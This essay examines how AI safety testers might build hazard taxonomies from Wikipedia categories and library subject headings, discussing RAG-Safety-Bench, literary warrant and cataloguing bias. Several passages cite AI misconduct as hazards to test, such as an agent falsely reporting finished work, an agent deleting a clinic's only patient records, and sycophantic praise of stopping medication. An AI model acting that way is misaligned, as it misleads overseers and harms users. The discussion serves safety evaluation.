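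The last version collected 98% of the encyclopedia as archaeology. But when the rule had good settings, human judges found that, on average, 84% of the articles it collected were on topic.

A rule that keeps the tree on topic can still miss hazards, because it favours headings that repeat the root's vocabulary, and a new danger may well have its own name. The rule also keeps or drops whole levels, so in the illustration it drops the four matching categories on the fourth level along with the five others. A better test is to go one level deeper than planned, read a sample of the new headings and count how many suggest a hazard not yet on the list. If hardly any do, the extra level is not worth the effort for that root.

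### Removing loops and duplicates

The easiest way to deal with loops is to visit each category only once, as was done for the list of writers. But if the program records only the path by which it first reached a category, the order of the search determines where that category ends up in the taxonomy.

*Fundamental statistical features and self-similar properties of tagged networks* (2008) uses a more careful procedure, which finds all the links in loops and deletes them one at a time, changing the network as little as possible, until no loop remains. Categories can keep several parents. The researchers applied the procedure to the English edition of October 2007, which had 265,432 categories and 543,722 links between them.

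Other projects cut much more to produce a true tree. *On Type-Aware Entity Retrieval* (2017) gave each category a single parent, the one with which it shared the most articles, and removed any category left without one. This reduced more than 1.16 million categories to about 423,000, arranged in up to 35 levels. The method suited the paper's purpose of improving searches for people, places and things, but anyone using it to build a hazard taxonomy would never look at almost two thirds of the headings.

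Giving each category only one parent can also hide hazards. An editor in Thornton's study wanted to file dog agility under both dogs and sports. A builder who sees it only under dogs might think of a chatbot whose training advice injures the animal, but miss one that urges an unfit owner to run the course. The builder should therefore judge each heading once but record all its parents.

Several projects go further and try to remove the loose associations. The survey *Machine Knowledge* (2020) describes an influential method with three steps: deleting categories that do not name a type of thing, testing with rules whether each remaining subcategory is really a kind of its parent, and building a graph without loops from the pairs that pass. Such cleaning helps but does not remove every error. *Wiki-CS* (2020), a dataset of computer science articles, used an existing tool to attach small categories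 to nearby prominent ones, and some of the results still contained unrelated articles. It also dropped every article that fitted more than one class, which would be a poor rule for hazards because they often span subjects, as medical fraud does.

A language model can now do some of the cleaning. In *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models* (2024), a model marked irrelevant links for deletion and classes with the same meaning for merging. The result was a loop-free network of about 17,000 classes. The model also checked 280 proposed new links and accepted 118. Someone building a hazard taxonomy can use a model to find duplicates, but should be more cautious about deleting links, because strict cleaning would remove the path from Pork to religious law.

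### From headings to hazards

Most of the remaining headings don't name a danger. For each one, the builder has to ask what an AI system could say or do on the subject that might hurt someone, and whom it would hurt. Under electric rail transport, for example, a chatbot could tell a teenager that the overhead wires are safe to touch when no train is coming. A builder who only looks for headings that sound dangerous will end up with weapons, poisons and crimes, which safety teams have already thought of.

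With hundreds of thousands of headings, a model has to make the first selection, and its errors will add up. Suppose 1% of 1.4 million headings suggest a hazard, and the model recognizes 90% of those but also flags 2% of the rest. It then flags

0.9 × 14,000 + 0.02 × 1,386,000 = 12,600 + 27,720 = 40,320

headings, more than two thirds of them wrongly, and it misses 1,400. Going through the flagged ones at a minute each would take one person about four months. That is much better than twelve years, though the method no longer looks almost free.

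Wrongly rejecting a heading is worse than wrongly flagging one, because a rejection may leave a hazard untested, while a false alarm takes up only a minute of somebody's time. The builder should therefore set the model to flag anything doubtful and have people read a random sample of the headings it rejected. Showing the model the articles as well as the heading will help only partly, because many articles are missing from categories where they belong.

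Recording the rejected hazards matters as much as recording the accepted ones. *Look Before You Jump In* has an appendix that gives the source of each hazard it includes and the reasons for excluding others, so a critic can object to a particular decision. If the builder publishes only the final list, a critic can't tell whether a missing hazard was rejected or overlooked.

Next, the builder merges headings that lead to the same hazard. A chatbot could wrongly say that a live wire is harmless when asked about railways, antique radios or home wiring, so one category for false reassurance about electricity covers all three. Grouping by what the system does and who gets hurt is more useful than grouping by subject. HarmfulQA's topics include Geometry and Poetry, for example, but a chatbot's score on Geometry would not help a reader much in judging how dangerous the chatbot is.

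Writing prompts helps show where the boundaries between hazards should be. Vidgen and colleagues spent ten weeks on the MLCommons taxonomy and refined its definitions and subcategories by drafting and reviewing prompts. If prompts written for two headings are interchangeable, the headings probably belong together, and if prompts under one heading need different marking rules, it should be split. Another team could use the same source and search but merge the resulting headings differently, so the builder should record which headings went into each hazard.

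### Writing and checking the test items

A program can produce thousands of prompts in minutes by filling a template with the name of every heading, but they would all test much the same thing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with people who write attacks on chatbots for a living or for research. One described coverage as trying to cover "the whole space of possible queries". That person and three others warned that coverage without diversity risks redundancy, because many prompts may differ by just a few words. The prompts therefore need to vary in who is asking and why, as well as in subject.

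A reviewer also has to check that each item tests the hazard it came from. Human experts reviewed every question in *LabSafety Bench* for relevance and practicality. An encyclopedia article makes this easier because the reviewer can look up the facts, but the article may be wrong or out of date, so a reviewer would want a second source on questions of safety.

### RAG-Safety-Bench as a documented case

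RAG-Safety-Bench, which appeared in September 2026, is the best-documented use of Wikipedia's categories in a safety test. Indira Saravanan and Fraser adapted AILuminate's taxonomy into 20 subcategories in six groups: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, nonviolent crimes, hate, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. They then chose Wikipedia categories to fit these hazards, whereas a purely encyclopedic taxonomy would derive its hazards from the categories. Wikipedia therefore supplied the text, but its categories could not add a hazard that AILuminate lacked.

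Claude Sonnet 4.5 first checked whether each article contained concrete information that could help someone do harm. It was instructed to reject purely historical or descriptive articles. For each article that passed, it wrote questions a real user might ask, quoted the passages that answered them, rated their severity and summarized what an unsafe reply would contain. The number of questions ranged from seven for one subcategory to 304 for another. GPT-4.1-mini later checked the final set against the articles and judged that they fully answered 58% of the questions and partly answered the rest.

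Under the instructions, Claude also had to reject an article when in doubt, because a false positive would harm this benchmark more than a false negative. This rule suits a test in which every question must have a dangerous answer in the article. A search for unknown hazards would need the opposite rule, keeping doubtful articles, because missing a hazard would be worse than including a harmless article.

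The source and the test format limited which hazards Indira Saravanan and Fraser included in their taxonomy. They dropped privacy and intellectual property because of the source, requests to generate harmful content because of the format, and specialized advice because it was hard to define. They dropped none of the four for being harmless, and they note that leaks of private information may be a concern in other systems that look up documents.

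A builder with a broader aim doesn't have to accept these limits. RAG-Safety-Bench requires the dangerous answer to be in the article because it measures what happens when a chatbot can read that answer. A general test can use the article only to suggest a hazard. For example, a chatbot could help a stalker find someone's home address even if the encyclopedia doesn't contain it, and an article on stalking would be enough to suggest that hazard. Ready text makes the encyclopedia attractive, but requiring a supporting passage for every item would leave out hazards like this one.

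The benchmark is meant to separate the effects of different documents on a chatbot's safety. Indira Saravanan and Fraser put the same questions to five openly available models under four conditions: with no document, with the article that held the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with unrelated articles. One model, Ministral-3-8B, gave accurate answers to 26% of the harmful questions with no document, 91% with the article that held the answer, and 1% with unrelated articles. Because the questions are the same in every condition, leaving out a hazard does not bias the comparison for the hazards the benchmark includes. Indira Saravanan and Fraser describe their harm categories as "non-exhaustive". Their questions do not test how a chatbot handles medical advice or private information, so they are not a full test of its overall safety.

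## Which harms an encyclopedia admits late or not at all

Librarians and Wikipedia's editors create headings only for subjects on which somebody has already published, so a hazard nobody has published on is missing before a taxonomy builder starts choosing categories. The builder never considers that hazard and so gives no reason for leaving it out. By contrast, Indira Saravanan and Fraser explained why they dropped four AILuminate categories that didn't suit questions based on Wikipedia, and readers can dispute their reasons.

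### Literary warrant

E. Wyndham Hulme, the librarian of the British Patent Office, introduced the term "literary warrant" in 1911. Hjørland (2007), in *Literary warrant (and other kinds of warrant)*, quotes a passage in which Hulme considers arranging chemistry books by the periodic table. The table has a place for every element, but nobody had yet published a book on the chemistry of iron or gold, so those places would have stayed empty. Hulme accepted a heading only once books on its subject existed, and he described defining headings as "the plotting of areas pre-existing in literature".

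Iron and gold were well known in 1911, but a scheme of this kind could still omit them because it reflects what people have written books about. A taxonomy builder therefore can't tell from a missing heading whether a subject is dangerous.

Chance also affects which topics get an entry. In 1969 a Danish researcher published a dissertation on autokinesis, a visual illusion, and the term entered the index of the Danish library classification. Hjørland points out that several hundred other illusions may have no entry, and that the classification had no class for visual illusions in general.

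Libraries differ in how much literature they require before creating a subject heading. Cataloguers at the Library of Congress create one the first time they meet a distinct topic in a work. Even so, El-Hoshy's dates show some long delays. The Library added "Internet Addiction" in 1998, six years after its heading for the internet itself, and "Segregation in Education" in 1955, although American states had segregated their schools for generations.

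### Wikipedia's sourcing rules

Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, as it stood in April 2024, a subject normally deserves its own article when reliable, independent sources have covered it in detail. Editors generally expect more than one source, and they don't count press releases or a brief burst of news. The guideline calls Wikipedia a "lagging indicator", like a statistic that shows how the economy was doing some time ago.

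This is stricter than the Library of Congress rule, which a single work can satisfy. It is looser than Hulme's in that newspapers count as well as books, and sources can be in any language.

Wikipedia's no original research policy limits what editors can write once an article exists. They may not announce a discovery, add unsourced material from their own experience, or combine statements from two sources to suggest a conclusion that neither source states. The policy gives the example of a sentence stating that the United Nations aims to maintain peace but there have been 160 wars since its creation. Both halves may be true, but together they suggest that the organization has failed, so an editor needs a source that has already made that argument.

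These rules keep gossip and hoaxes out of the encyclopedia. But someone looking for hazards needs early warnings, first-hand complaints, and analysis of what happens when two harmless things are combined. The rules exclude most of that material until someone else has published it.

Wikipedia's rules affect categories indirectly, since a category is a group of articles. The notability guideline restricts which subjects get their own articles but doesn't govern what goes inside them, so editors can cover a hazard in a paragraph of another article long before it has its own. Someone who builds a taxonomy by reading the articles will therefore find more hazards than someone who only collects headings.

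### Hazards likely to be missing

New harms are the most obvious gap. Suppose a company lets its assistant make phone calls, and in the first week the assistant mishears a receptionist and cancels a patient's dialysis appointment. The patient's family knows, and perhaps the company does. Even if a newspaper reported the mistake, one story would probably not be enough for an encyclopedia article, so a taxonomy built from the encyclopedia's categories would have no heading for it.

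Some harms exist only in the exchange between a user and a system. A man who suspects his neighbours of spying might ask a chatbot about them every evening for a month, while the chatbot agrees with him a little more each time. No single reply needs to contain a dangerous fact. An encyclopedia can cover paranoia in one article and chatbots in another without describing this harm, which comes from the month of conversation. A benchmark that sends single prompts, such as AILuminate, would not reproduce that conversation even if its taxonomy had a heading for the harm.

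Other harms build up from events too small for anyone to report. If a chatbot suggests slightly lower salary demands to women than to men, each suggestion may look reasonable, but millions of them could lower women's pay. Records of AI incidents are an obvious second source of hazards, but they can miss such harms too. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of individual incidents in 13 categories of harm, and its makers warn that it doesn't capture harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to AI. Wikipedia does cover that example, in its article on technological unemployment. But even with a heading for unequal pay, a tester would have to compare many of the chatbot's replies to men and women to find the problem, because marking them one at a time would show nothing wrong.

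Things covered under separate headings can be dangerous in combination even when none is dangerous alone. For example, a clinic might ask an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to free up space on a server. If the agent has permission to delete anything, it may delete the only copy of the patients' records. Wikipedia has articles on AI agents and on database security, but an editor could not have combined them to describe this danger until a published source had done so.

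A builder is free to combine headings, but there are too many combinations to check them all. The earlier estimate assumed that 14,000 of Wikipedia's categories suggest a hazard. The number of pairs among n headings is n(n − 1)/2, which here gives

14,000 × 13,999 / 2 ≈ 98 million.

One person spending a minute on each pair would need more than 800 years of full-time work. Those pairs might not include the clinic's server, because a builder could easily have rejected file storage as harmless.

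An encyclopedia may also cover harms to people who publish little late or not at all, because it relies on published sources. Hjørland notes that a classification based on literary warrant is poorly suited to documents unlike those it was built from, such as the literature of another culture. Suppose a chatbot mistranslates a pesticide label for farm workers who speak Mixtec, an Indigenous language of Mexico, and they return to a field too soon after spraying. The workers may be the first to notice the mistake, but their account can't support a Wikipedia article until a journalist or researcher publishes it. Incident records may not help either, because MIT takes its cases from a database of voluntary reports and warns of sampling bias.

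An AI system can fail in ways that have little to do with the subject it is working on. For example, an agent might falsely report that it has tested a bridge-design program or checked a tax return. An encyclopedia's headings mostly name subjects rather than behaviours like false reporting. Someone who starts from Bridges will think of wrong answers about bridges, and may never ask whether the agent did the work it reported.

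Wikipedia has articles on some of these behaviours, such as hallucination, the tendency of language models to present false information as fact. These articles are grouped with others on AI, so someone who starts building a taxonomy from engineering or taxation may not come across them.

### Three harms from 2025

Three cases from 2025 test these predictions. They are too few to measure how often an encyclopedia misses a hazard, but varied enough to show where the argument is strong or weak.

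The timeline is clearest for psychosis associated with chatbots, in which a person develops delusions while using a chatbot, often intensely. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a November 2023 editorial that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. Newspapers began to describe many such cases in the spring of 2025. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues examined 17 cases reported in news articles between April and June, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025).

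Wikipedia had an article on chatbot psychosis by August 2025. Cliffipedia's page *Chatbot psychosis*, which comes from an offline copy of Wikipedia labelled with that month, mentions a law on AI therapy that Illinois passed in August. The article therefore appeared at most five months after the earliest of the 17 stories and at most 21 months after Østergaard's warning.

Medical journals were slower than Wikipedia. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), published in the last quarter of the year, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. The University of California, San Francisco, where the four authors work, calls it probably the first clinical description of such a case (*Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*). A builder who used Wikipedia in September 2025 could therefore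 have found this hazard before one who waited for clinical reports.

Someone building the taxonomy in 2024 would probably have found headings for psychosis and for chatbots but none that connected them. A test would have been most useful then, because it could have come before the wave of cases in 2025.

Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, took longer to attract wide attention. Researchers at Anthropic documented it in 2022. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained of extravagant praise, including congratulations to someone who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI listed inadequate testing for sycophancy before release among the causes.

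By 2026 Wikipedia had a detailed article on AI sycophancy, so an encyclopedia can include failures of the AI system itself. A behaviour gets an article once it has a name and enough people write about it. The article gives a tester a reason to look for sycophancy, but the tester still has to decide where to look. A chatbot can flatter a user about medication, a business plan or a poem, and a single set of sycophancy prompts could easily miss the cases where flattery is dangerous.

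An encyclopedia would have done well in the third case. Doctors reported in August 2025 that a 60-year-old man had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. He had bromism, which doctors knew well in the nineteenth century, when bromides were common sedatives. Wikipedia has an article on it. A taxonomy builder who reached that article and asked how a chatbot could cause the illness might well have thought of bad dietary advice.

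Bromism is an old danger that a chatbot can cause in a new way, so existing publications were enough for an encyclopedia heading. Delusions that develop over weeks of conversation had no such literature. The encyclopedia is most useful for finding old dangers like bromism and the bleach and vinegar example.

### What faster editing would fix

Defenders of the method can reply that Wikipedia's editors add new topics quickly and fill gaps over time. The article on chatbot psychosis supports them, and Wikipedia also has articles on AI alignment and AI takeover. Someone who builds a taxonomy today will find articles on many AI hazards that had none a few years ago.

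This speed has limits. Willison (2025) quotes a Wikipedia guideline of 24 November 2025 against using language models to write new articles from scratch, so a volunteer still has to write the first version of each one. Articles can also be deleted. In 2026 an editor nominated for deletion the article on model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. Nominations often fail, but the possibility of deletion is another reason to work from a dated copy.

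A simple calculation shows how much difference speed makes. If λ new hazards a year eventually get a heading, and each waits L years on average, then in the long run about

missing hazards = λ × L

are waiting at any moment. With 12 new hazards a year and a wait of 21 months, as in the case of Østergaard's warning, 12 × 1.75 = 21 are missing. With a wait of five months the number falls to 12 × 5/12 = 5. Hazards that never get a heading are a separate problem, because they accumulate. If there are four of these a year, 20 will be missing after five years, no matter how fast the editors work.

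Faster editing would therefore help most with new harms and with dangerous combinations that somebody has already described. It would do little for the farm workers, because the delay there comes before an editor has anything to cite. UIA's encyclopedia could shorten the wait for a new harm because it accepts some problems that experts have only predicted, but it too requires serious publications.

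The other omissions follow from organizing by subject. An encyclopedia can name a harm or behaviour by adding an article on it, such as one on chatbot psychosis, sycophancy or technological unemployment. But the new article doesn't lead someone building a taxonomy to ask, under every other heading, what happens over a long conversation, across a million replies or when an agent misreports its own work. The encyclopedia also leaves out combinations that nobody has thought to write about.

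A tester should add such questions by hand, but the additions then depend on what the tester happens to know, which is the weakness the encyclopedia was supposed to correct. They also have to apply to more than one place in the tree. Adding "false reports of finished work" as a category under AI would produce a few prompts about AI, but the tester needs to check for the same failure in prompts about bridges, tax returns and hospital records.

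## Biases that subject headings and encyclopedia categories pass on

Even a hazard that has a heading can be distorted in the taxonomy, because somebody chose the heading's name and place with a particular reader in mind. Librarians have documented such choices for more than fifty years. Nobody seems to have tested whether the resulting biases carry over into safety evaluations, so any account of how they would is inferred from how builders use headings. They could carry over in four ways: a heading can implicitly refer to one group of people, its name can imply a judgement, a subject can be scattered across many headings, or a subject can have no heading at all.

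### The reader cataloguers had in mind

In 1951 David Haykin, head of subject cataloguing at the Library of Congress, set out the Library's rule that the heading for a subject should be the one "which the reader will seek in the catalog", as far as cataloguers could know or guess it. The rule makes books easier to find mainly for people who think like the reader the cataloguers imagine. In 1977 Joan Marshall described that reader as "American/Western European, Christian, white, heterosexual, and male". *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies* (Knowlton, 2005) treats this as the central point of the critics' case.

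The best-known collection of examples is Sanford Berman's *Prejudices and Antipathies* (1971). Berman, an American cataloguer, reviewed the Library of Congress's headings for groups of people and suggested changes to 225 of them, including "Yellow peril" and "Jewish question". The Library linked "Gipsies" to "Rogues and vagabonds". It also linked "Lynching" to the administration of criminal justice, which implied that lynching was a legal process. It had headings for Jewish criminals and "Negro criminals" but none for white criminals.

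Some reviewers praised the book, while one called Berman emotional and bitter for reading sinister politics into a technical question. Others argued that the headings only reflected bias in the books being catalogued. Many librarians also resisted changing headings because it took so much work in a card catalogue. This became much easier when the Library computerized its catalogue in 1986.

Knowlton checked the headings again in July 2003. The Library had changed 88 of the 225 (39%) almost exactly as Berman suggested and 54 (24%) in ways that partly met the objection. Another 80 (36%) were unchanged. These counts leave three headings unaccounted for. Berman had guessed that the Library had adopted no more than half of the suggestions.

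The 36% overstates how much bias was left, since some of the unchanged headings reflect a difference of opinion. For example, Berman wanted a link between "Poor" and "Capitalism", which a cataloguer could reasonably refuse. The percentages also don't measure bias in the headings as a whole, because Berman chose the 225 headings because he found them objectionable.

Knowlton found that two main biases remained. Religious headings that named no religion referred to Christianity, and some terms from American history and geography did not mention the United States. A search for offensive language would miss both biases because neither involves an insulting word.

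### Unmarked defaults

Howard and Knowlton (2018), in *Browsing through Bias*, found the same pattern in the Library of Congress Classification, the scheme most often used to shelve books in American academic libraries. It has entries for Black dolls, the African American press and drug abuse among ethnic minorities but no matching entries for white people, so anything without a racial or ethnic label is white by default.

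The Dewey Decimal Classification is more lopsided. Seven of the ten divisions in its religion class, 220 to 280, cover the Bible and Christianity. Islam, Judaism, Hinduism, Buddhism and all other faiths, which together have most of the world's believers, share one division, 290, "Other religions".

Volunteers can produce the same pattern without a library rule. In 2013 the novelist Amanda Filipacchi noticed that Wikipedia editors were moving women, but not men, from the category "American novelists" to "American women novelists". If this had continued, only men would have remained in the general category.

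An unmarked default, such as light skin, would probably affect a hazard taxonomy's test items more than its list of categories. A builder working on "Skin diseases" might test whether a chatbot recognizes an infection from a description of red, swollen skin. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so a chatbot could pass that test and still tell a Black user that an infected leg is nothing to worry about. A coverage table would not show this gap, because the category itself covers everyone.

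Dewey's religion class would have a similar effect. One test item per division would give seven on the Bible and Christianity and one on all other religions (division 290). That item would probably not be about a diabetic asking how to adjust insulin while fasting for Ramadan, although a wrong answer could put the user in hospital.

Headings can also misrepresent the groups they cover. Howard and Knowlton cite the librarian Kathleen Bethel's criticism that the classification treats Black people as "passive objects acted on", in entries such as "Slavery question". A builder who starts from such entries would tend to write prompts about Black people, such as requests for racist jokes. Those prompts are useful, but they don't test what happens when a Black user asks about a rash, a mortgage or a traffic stop. Recording the imagined user for each test item would show whether the test set has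 this gap.

### Loaded names

The longest public dispute over a single heading was about "Illegal aliens". Students at Dartmouth College found the heading while doing research and took up the issue in 2014, according to Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term 'Illegal Aliens'* (2016). In March 2016 the Library of Congress concluded that the phrase had become pejorative. It would instead use two headings, "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration", according to a statement reproduced in Small Town Immigration's *Library of Congress to Cancel the Subject Heading "Illegal Aliens"* (2016). Roll Call reported that about 6,900 records would need revision.

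Within weeks, a member of Congress introduced a bill to forbid the Library of Congress from replacing the subject heading "Illegal aliens", according to C&RL News' *Administrative action lands Library of Congress in "immigration" imbroglio*. The House Appropriations Committee then voted to keep the heading, according to PBS's *GOP reinstates usage of 'illegal alien' in Library of Congress' records*. Congress had never before interfered in a subject heading, according to the Wikipedia article *Illegal aliens (Library of Congress Subject Heading)*.

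The Library finally dropped the heading in November 2021, but chose "Illegal immigration" over "Unauthorized immigration". People on both sides evidently thought the name mattered. The American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive 'Illegal aliens' Subject Headings* (2021) called the old terms "outdated and dehumanizing", while a critic quoted in infoDOCKET's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive Illegal Aliens Subject Headings* (2021) attributed the change to a "progressive preference to control language".

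The old heading "Illegal aliens" could matter to a taxonomy builder too, because it described a person and an offence in one phrase. *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings "Aliens" and "Illegal Aliens"*, from FDLP, the US programme that supplies government documents to libraries, shows how cataloguers separated the two. They used to list a report on deterring illegal employment under "Illegal aliens—Employment—Government policy", and now list it under "Foreign workers—Government policy" and "Illegal immigration".

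Someone looking for hazards under the old heading would probably think of users who want to cross a border undetected or hire workers off the books. The heading "Foreign workers" might instead bring to mind a chatbot that tells a cleaner her employer has the right to keep her passport. Both hazards deserve a test item, but the heading affects whether people see the immigrant as a suspect or a possible victim.

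The position of a heading can imply a judgement as well. In the Library's shelf classification, "Sexual deviations" comes immediately before bisexuality and homosexuality. A taxonomy builder reading down the page could easily put all three under sexual offences and never consider the risk of a chatbot recommending "conversion" treatment to a gay teenager.

### Names changed by government order

Governments can also impose a name. The US Board on Geographic Names normally sets place names for federal use, but presidents and Congress have sometimes ordered changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Actions* (2026). The Library generally follows the Board. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed the Gulf of America and Denali, in Alaska, changed back to Mount McKinley.

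The Library of Congress (2025) dated its list of proposed changes 13 February and asked for comments by 18 February. The email announcing the list of 45 revisions went out on the day of that deadline, according to a cataloguer's account reposted by Currier. In a letter reproduced by Stephen's Lighthouse, the American Library Association's subject committee objected that the changes were "not based on literary warrant, but political concerns". The Library made the changes in March.

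On 27 August 2026, Trump ordered agencies to call Lake Ontario "Lake America". The Library of Congress approved the new heading fifteen days later, on 11 September, according to Fox (2026), in *Library of Congress*. The Library allowed no comment period and cited a 1947 law on standard place names (Library of Congress, 2026). By contrast, it took about seven years to drop the heading "Illegal aliens" after the Dartmouth campaign began.

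Canada's national library responded by creating its own heading for Lake Ontario and telling its staff to stop assigning the American one, according to Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)"* (2026). A taxonomy builder who starts from the Canadian headings would now find the lake under a different name than one who starts from the American headings.

Changing place names in subject headings would do little damage to a taxonomy's coverage. The Library of Congress approved changing "Oil spills—Mexico, Gulf of" to "Oil spills—America, Gulf of" and kept the heading for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster under it. The old place names also remain as cross-references.

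The test items are more at risk, because a program that pastes headings into prompts could ask whether it is safe to drink from Lake America, which few users would type. The librarian who runs Everybody's Libraries is keeping "Lake Ontario" in an online catalogue for this reason, and notes that many American libraries adopted the 2025 names by default because they import records automatically. A builder who downloads a category system gets its names the same way, and should therefore keep the cross-references along with the headings and write prompts in the words users would choose.

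### Scattered subjects

The designers of the Library of Congress Classification chose about twenty main classes around 1900, and these tend to match the university departments of the time. Books in a field that crosses departments are therefore scattered across the library. Even historians have this problem. Howard and Knowlton cite a finding that more than half of the books reviewed in leading history journals had shelf numbers outside history.

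Howard and Knowlton set out to list every place in the Library of Congress Classification that could hold material on African American studies. The main one, E185, is part of the history of the Americas but also covers rhetoric, population studies and humour. An earlier librarian called it "the hall-closet of classification". To find the rest, Howard and Knowlton searched the whole scheme for words such as "Black" and "minorities", for topics that mostly affect African Americans, and for a hundred well-known names. They found separate places for African American philosophy, astrology and etiquette, among others.

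They also quote Hope Olson's *The Power to Name* (2001), an article on how library catalogues represent people. Olson describes readers with interests outside the mainstream who find nothing, or who find something and miss other important works. The second outcome is worse for a taxonomy builder, who would notice the gap after finding nothing but may assume that E185 covers the whole subject.

A hospital chatbot might tell a nurse that a Black patient in severe pain from sickle cell disease is probably just seeking drugs. This hazard involves a blood disease, drug abuse and racial discrimination, which a subject-based scheme places far apart. Someone building a hazard taxonomy could go through all three subjects and list wrong dosages, drug dealing and racist insults, but miss this hazard.

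Scattering could in principle help, since it gives the builder several chances to notice a hazard. Suppose the chance of noticing it is 80% at a heading devoted to it, but only 10% at each of five headings where it is a side issue. The chance of noticing it at least once is then

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The builder would need sixteen such headings to get back to 80%. These figures are invented, and the calculation overstates the builder's chances because it treats each heading as independent. A person who overlooks racial bias under blood diseases is likely to overlook it under drug abuse too.

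Subject headings have long given librarians a partial remedy. Julia Pettee pointed out in 1946 that sugar belongs to chemistry, agriculture and the applied arts, and that a single heading can bring the three together. Wikipedia's categories can do the same. The danger is greatest when a builder works from a shelf classification or reduces a network of categories to a strict tree. A builder could also apply Howard and Knowlton's search method to hazards by choosing a group of people, such as wheelchair users, and searching the whole system for anything that affects them.

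### Missing headings

Literary warrant can leave odd gaps. Howard and Knowlton found shelf numbers for Black Baptist and Black Methodist sermons but none for Black Pentecostalist sermons, presumably because the Library had not acquired enough books of them.

In *An Analysis of Topical Coverage of Wikipedia*, Halavais and Lackaff (2008) looked for uneven coverage by comparing the spread of Wikipedia's topics with that of published books, and then with the topics in specialist encyclopedias from three academic fields. In the abstract, which Krause (2008) quotes in *Just what are those Wikipedia people talking about?*, they attribute the unevenness to editors' interests and name the traditional sciences as better covered than some other areas.

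Comparing Wikipedia with published books can show where volunteers have neglected a subject that authors and publishers take seriously, but it can't reveal subjects that both neglect. If few books discuss the dangers of home births in rural Nepal and Wikipedia has little on them either, the comparison will show no gap.

Unequal participation doesn't always produce unequal coverage. Women made up about 13% of Wikipedia's contributors in surveys from around 2009, but in *Gender Bias in Wikipedia Coverage?*, Reagle found that Wikipedia did much better than the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on a list of notable women compiled by the National Women's History Project. *Britannica* lacked 64 of them. Historians had already singled out these women, so the comparison doesn't show how well either encyclopedia covers dangers that mostly affect women, such as partners using chatbots to write threats.

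Wikipedia's own researchers have since tried to map the problem more broadly. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020) considers which audiences, groups and cultures might be underrepresented among contributors and readers as well as in the articles. It warns that the inequalities behind these gaps are hard to measure.

The gaps are easier to see across languages, because very few categories exist in all ten of the Wikipedia editions that España-Bonet and colleagues compared. Many of the differences must be harmless, such as categories for local football clubs, but some could hide a danger. For example, people in one district might use the same word for an edible wild yam and a poisonous one that needs days of soaking. A chatbot that has information only about the edible plant could give a family there a dangerous recipe. Someone building a hazard taxonomy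 from the English edition might find no category that leads to this hazard, and translating the category list would not add one.

### Headings that reflect the literature

Berman's critics had a reasonable point that headings reflect the books they index. A historian of antisemitism has to find books that discuss a "Jewish question", and a catalogue that omits the phrase could make that harder.

The argument is much weaker as a defence of a hazard taxonomy. If the literature is biased and headings reflect it faithfully, a taxonomy built from those headings will be biased too. A library can justify that because its purpose is to lead readers to existing books, but a safety tester is trying to protect people, including those whom authors have ignored or insulted.

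Literary warrant doesn't explain every heading. Many books about criminals must have been about white ones, yet only Jewish and Black criminals had their own headings when Berman wrote. The American Library Association's committee noted that the name "Gulf of America" was less than a month old when the Library of Congress proposed it as a heading, so hardly any literature could have used it. In that case, literary warrant would have kept a political decision out of the catalogue. A taxonomy builder who drops the principle altogether would lose this protection.

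### Repairs and their limits

Many library headings have changed, which is a better defence of them. Knowlton concluded that the Library of Congress had addressed bias seriously, and a builder who downloads its headings today will not find "Yellow peril". The Library is still making changes, and in May 2026 it replaced "Chehalis Indians", its heading for a people of British Columbia, with "Sts'ailes Indians".

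Some critics worry that correcting individual headings hides the assumptions the system rests on, Tignor reports in *Critical Cataloging*, a visual timeline of the changes Berman asked for. Emily Drabinski, a former president of the American Library Association, has argued that bias in catalogues is disguised as technical objectivity, according to LLRX's *Classification as Colonization*.

The evidence supports a narrower version of this worry. Most of the repairs replaced words, which are the easiest thing to fix. Replacing "Mohammedanism" with "Islam" was right, but a new name doesn't add anything about fasting and insulin. The biases that Knowlton still found in 2003 were unmarked defaults, where a heading treats one group as the norm without naming it, and Howard and Knowlton still found subjects scattered across the shelves in 2018. A taxonomy builder should therefore spend less time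 looking for offensive names and more time asking who is missing from each category.

Wikipedia might do better or worse than the Library on any of these biases. Filipacchi was a reader who could see the change as it happened and complain about it. But Wikipedia has no published list of its biases comparable to Berman's to measure progress against.

### Safety tests already lean towards English

Safety tests also lean toward English, so they don't offset an encyclopedia's bias in that direction. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025. They note that 78.5% of the safety datasets listed in an earlier survey are in English only.

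Even the datasets made for other languages favour a few large ones. The review found 111 languages, with Chinese, French and Italian the most common. The reviewers used a scale that sorts languages by the digital text and tools available for them. On this scale, 89.7% of the datasets included at least one language from the best-supplied class, and only 7.7% included one from the class with almost no digital presence. These figures overstate how well smaller languages are covered, because a dataset counts even if it includes only one of them.

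Several of the reviewed studies found that models behave less safely in other languages than in English. Test builders often respond by machine-translating English prompts, which can introduce errors and irrelevant cultural references. Even a perfect translation leaves the list of hazards unchanged, so a prompt about American gun law would still cover the same law when translated into Yoruba.

An English-language encyclopedia is therefore a poor way to correct existing hazard lists. If its headings largely agree with those lists, part of the reason may be that people with similar backgrounds wrote both. Using several language editions would help if the taxonomy's builder looks for hazards in each one separately instead of translating the English list.

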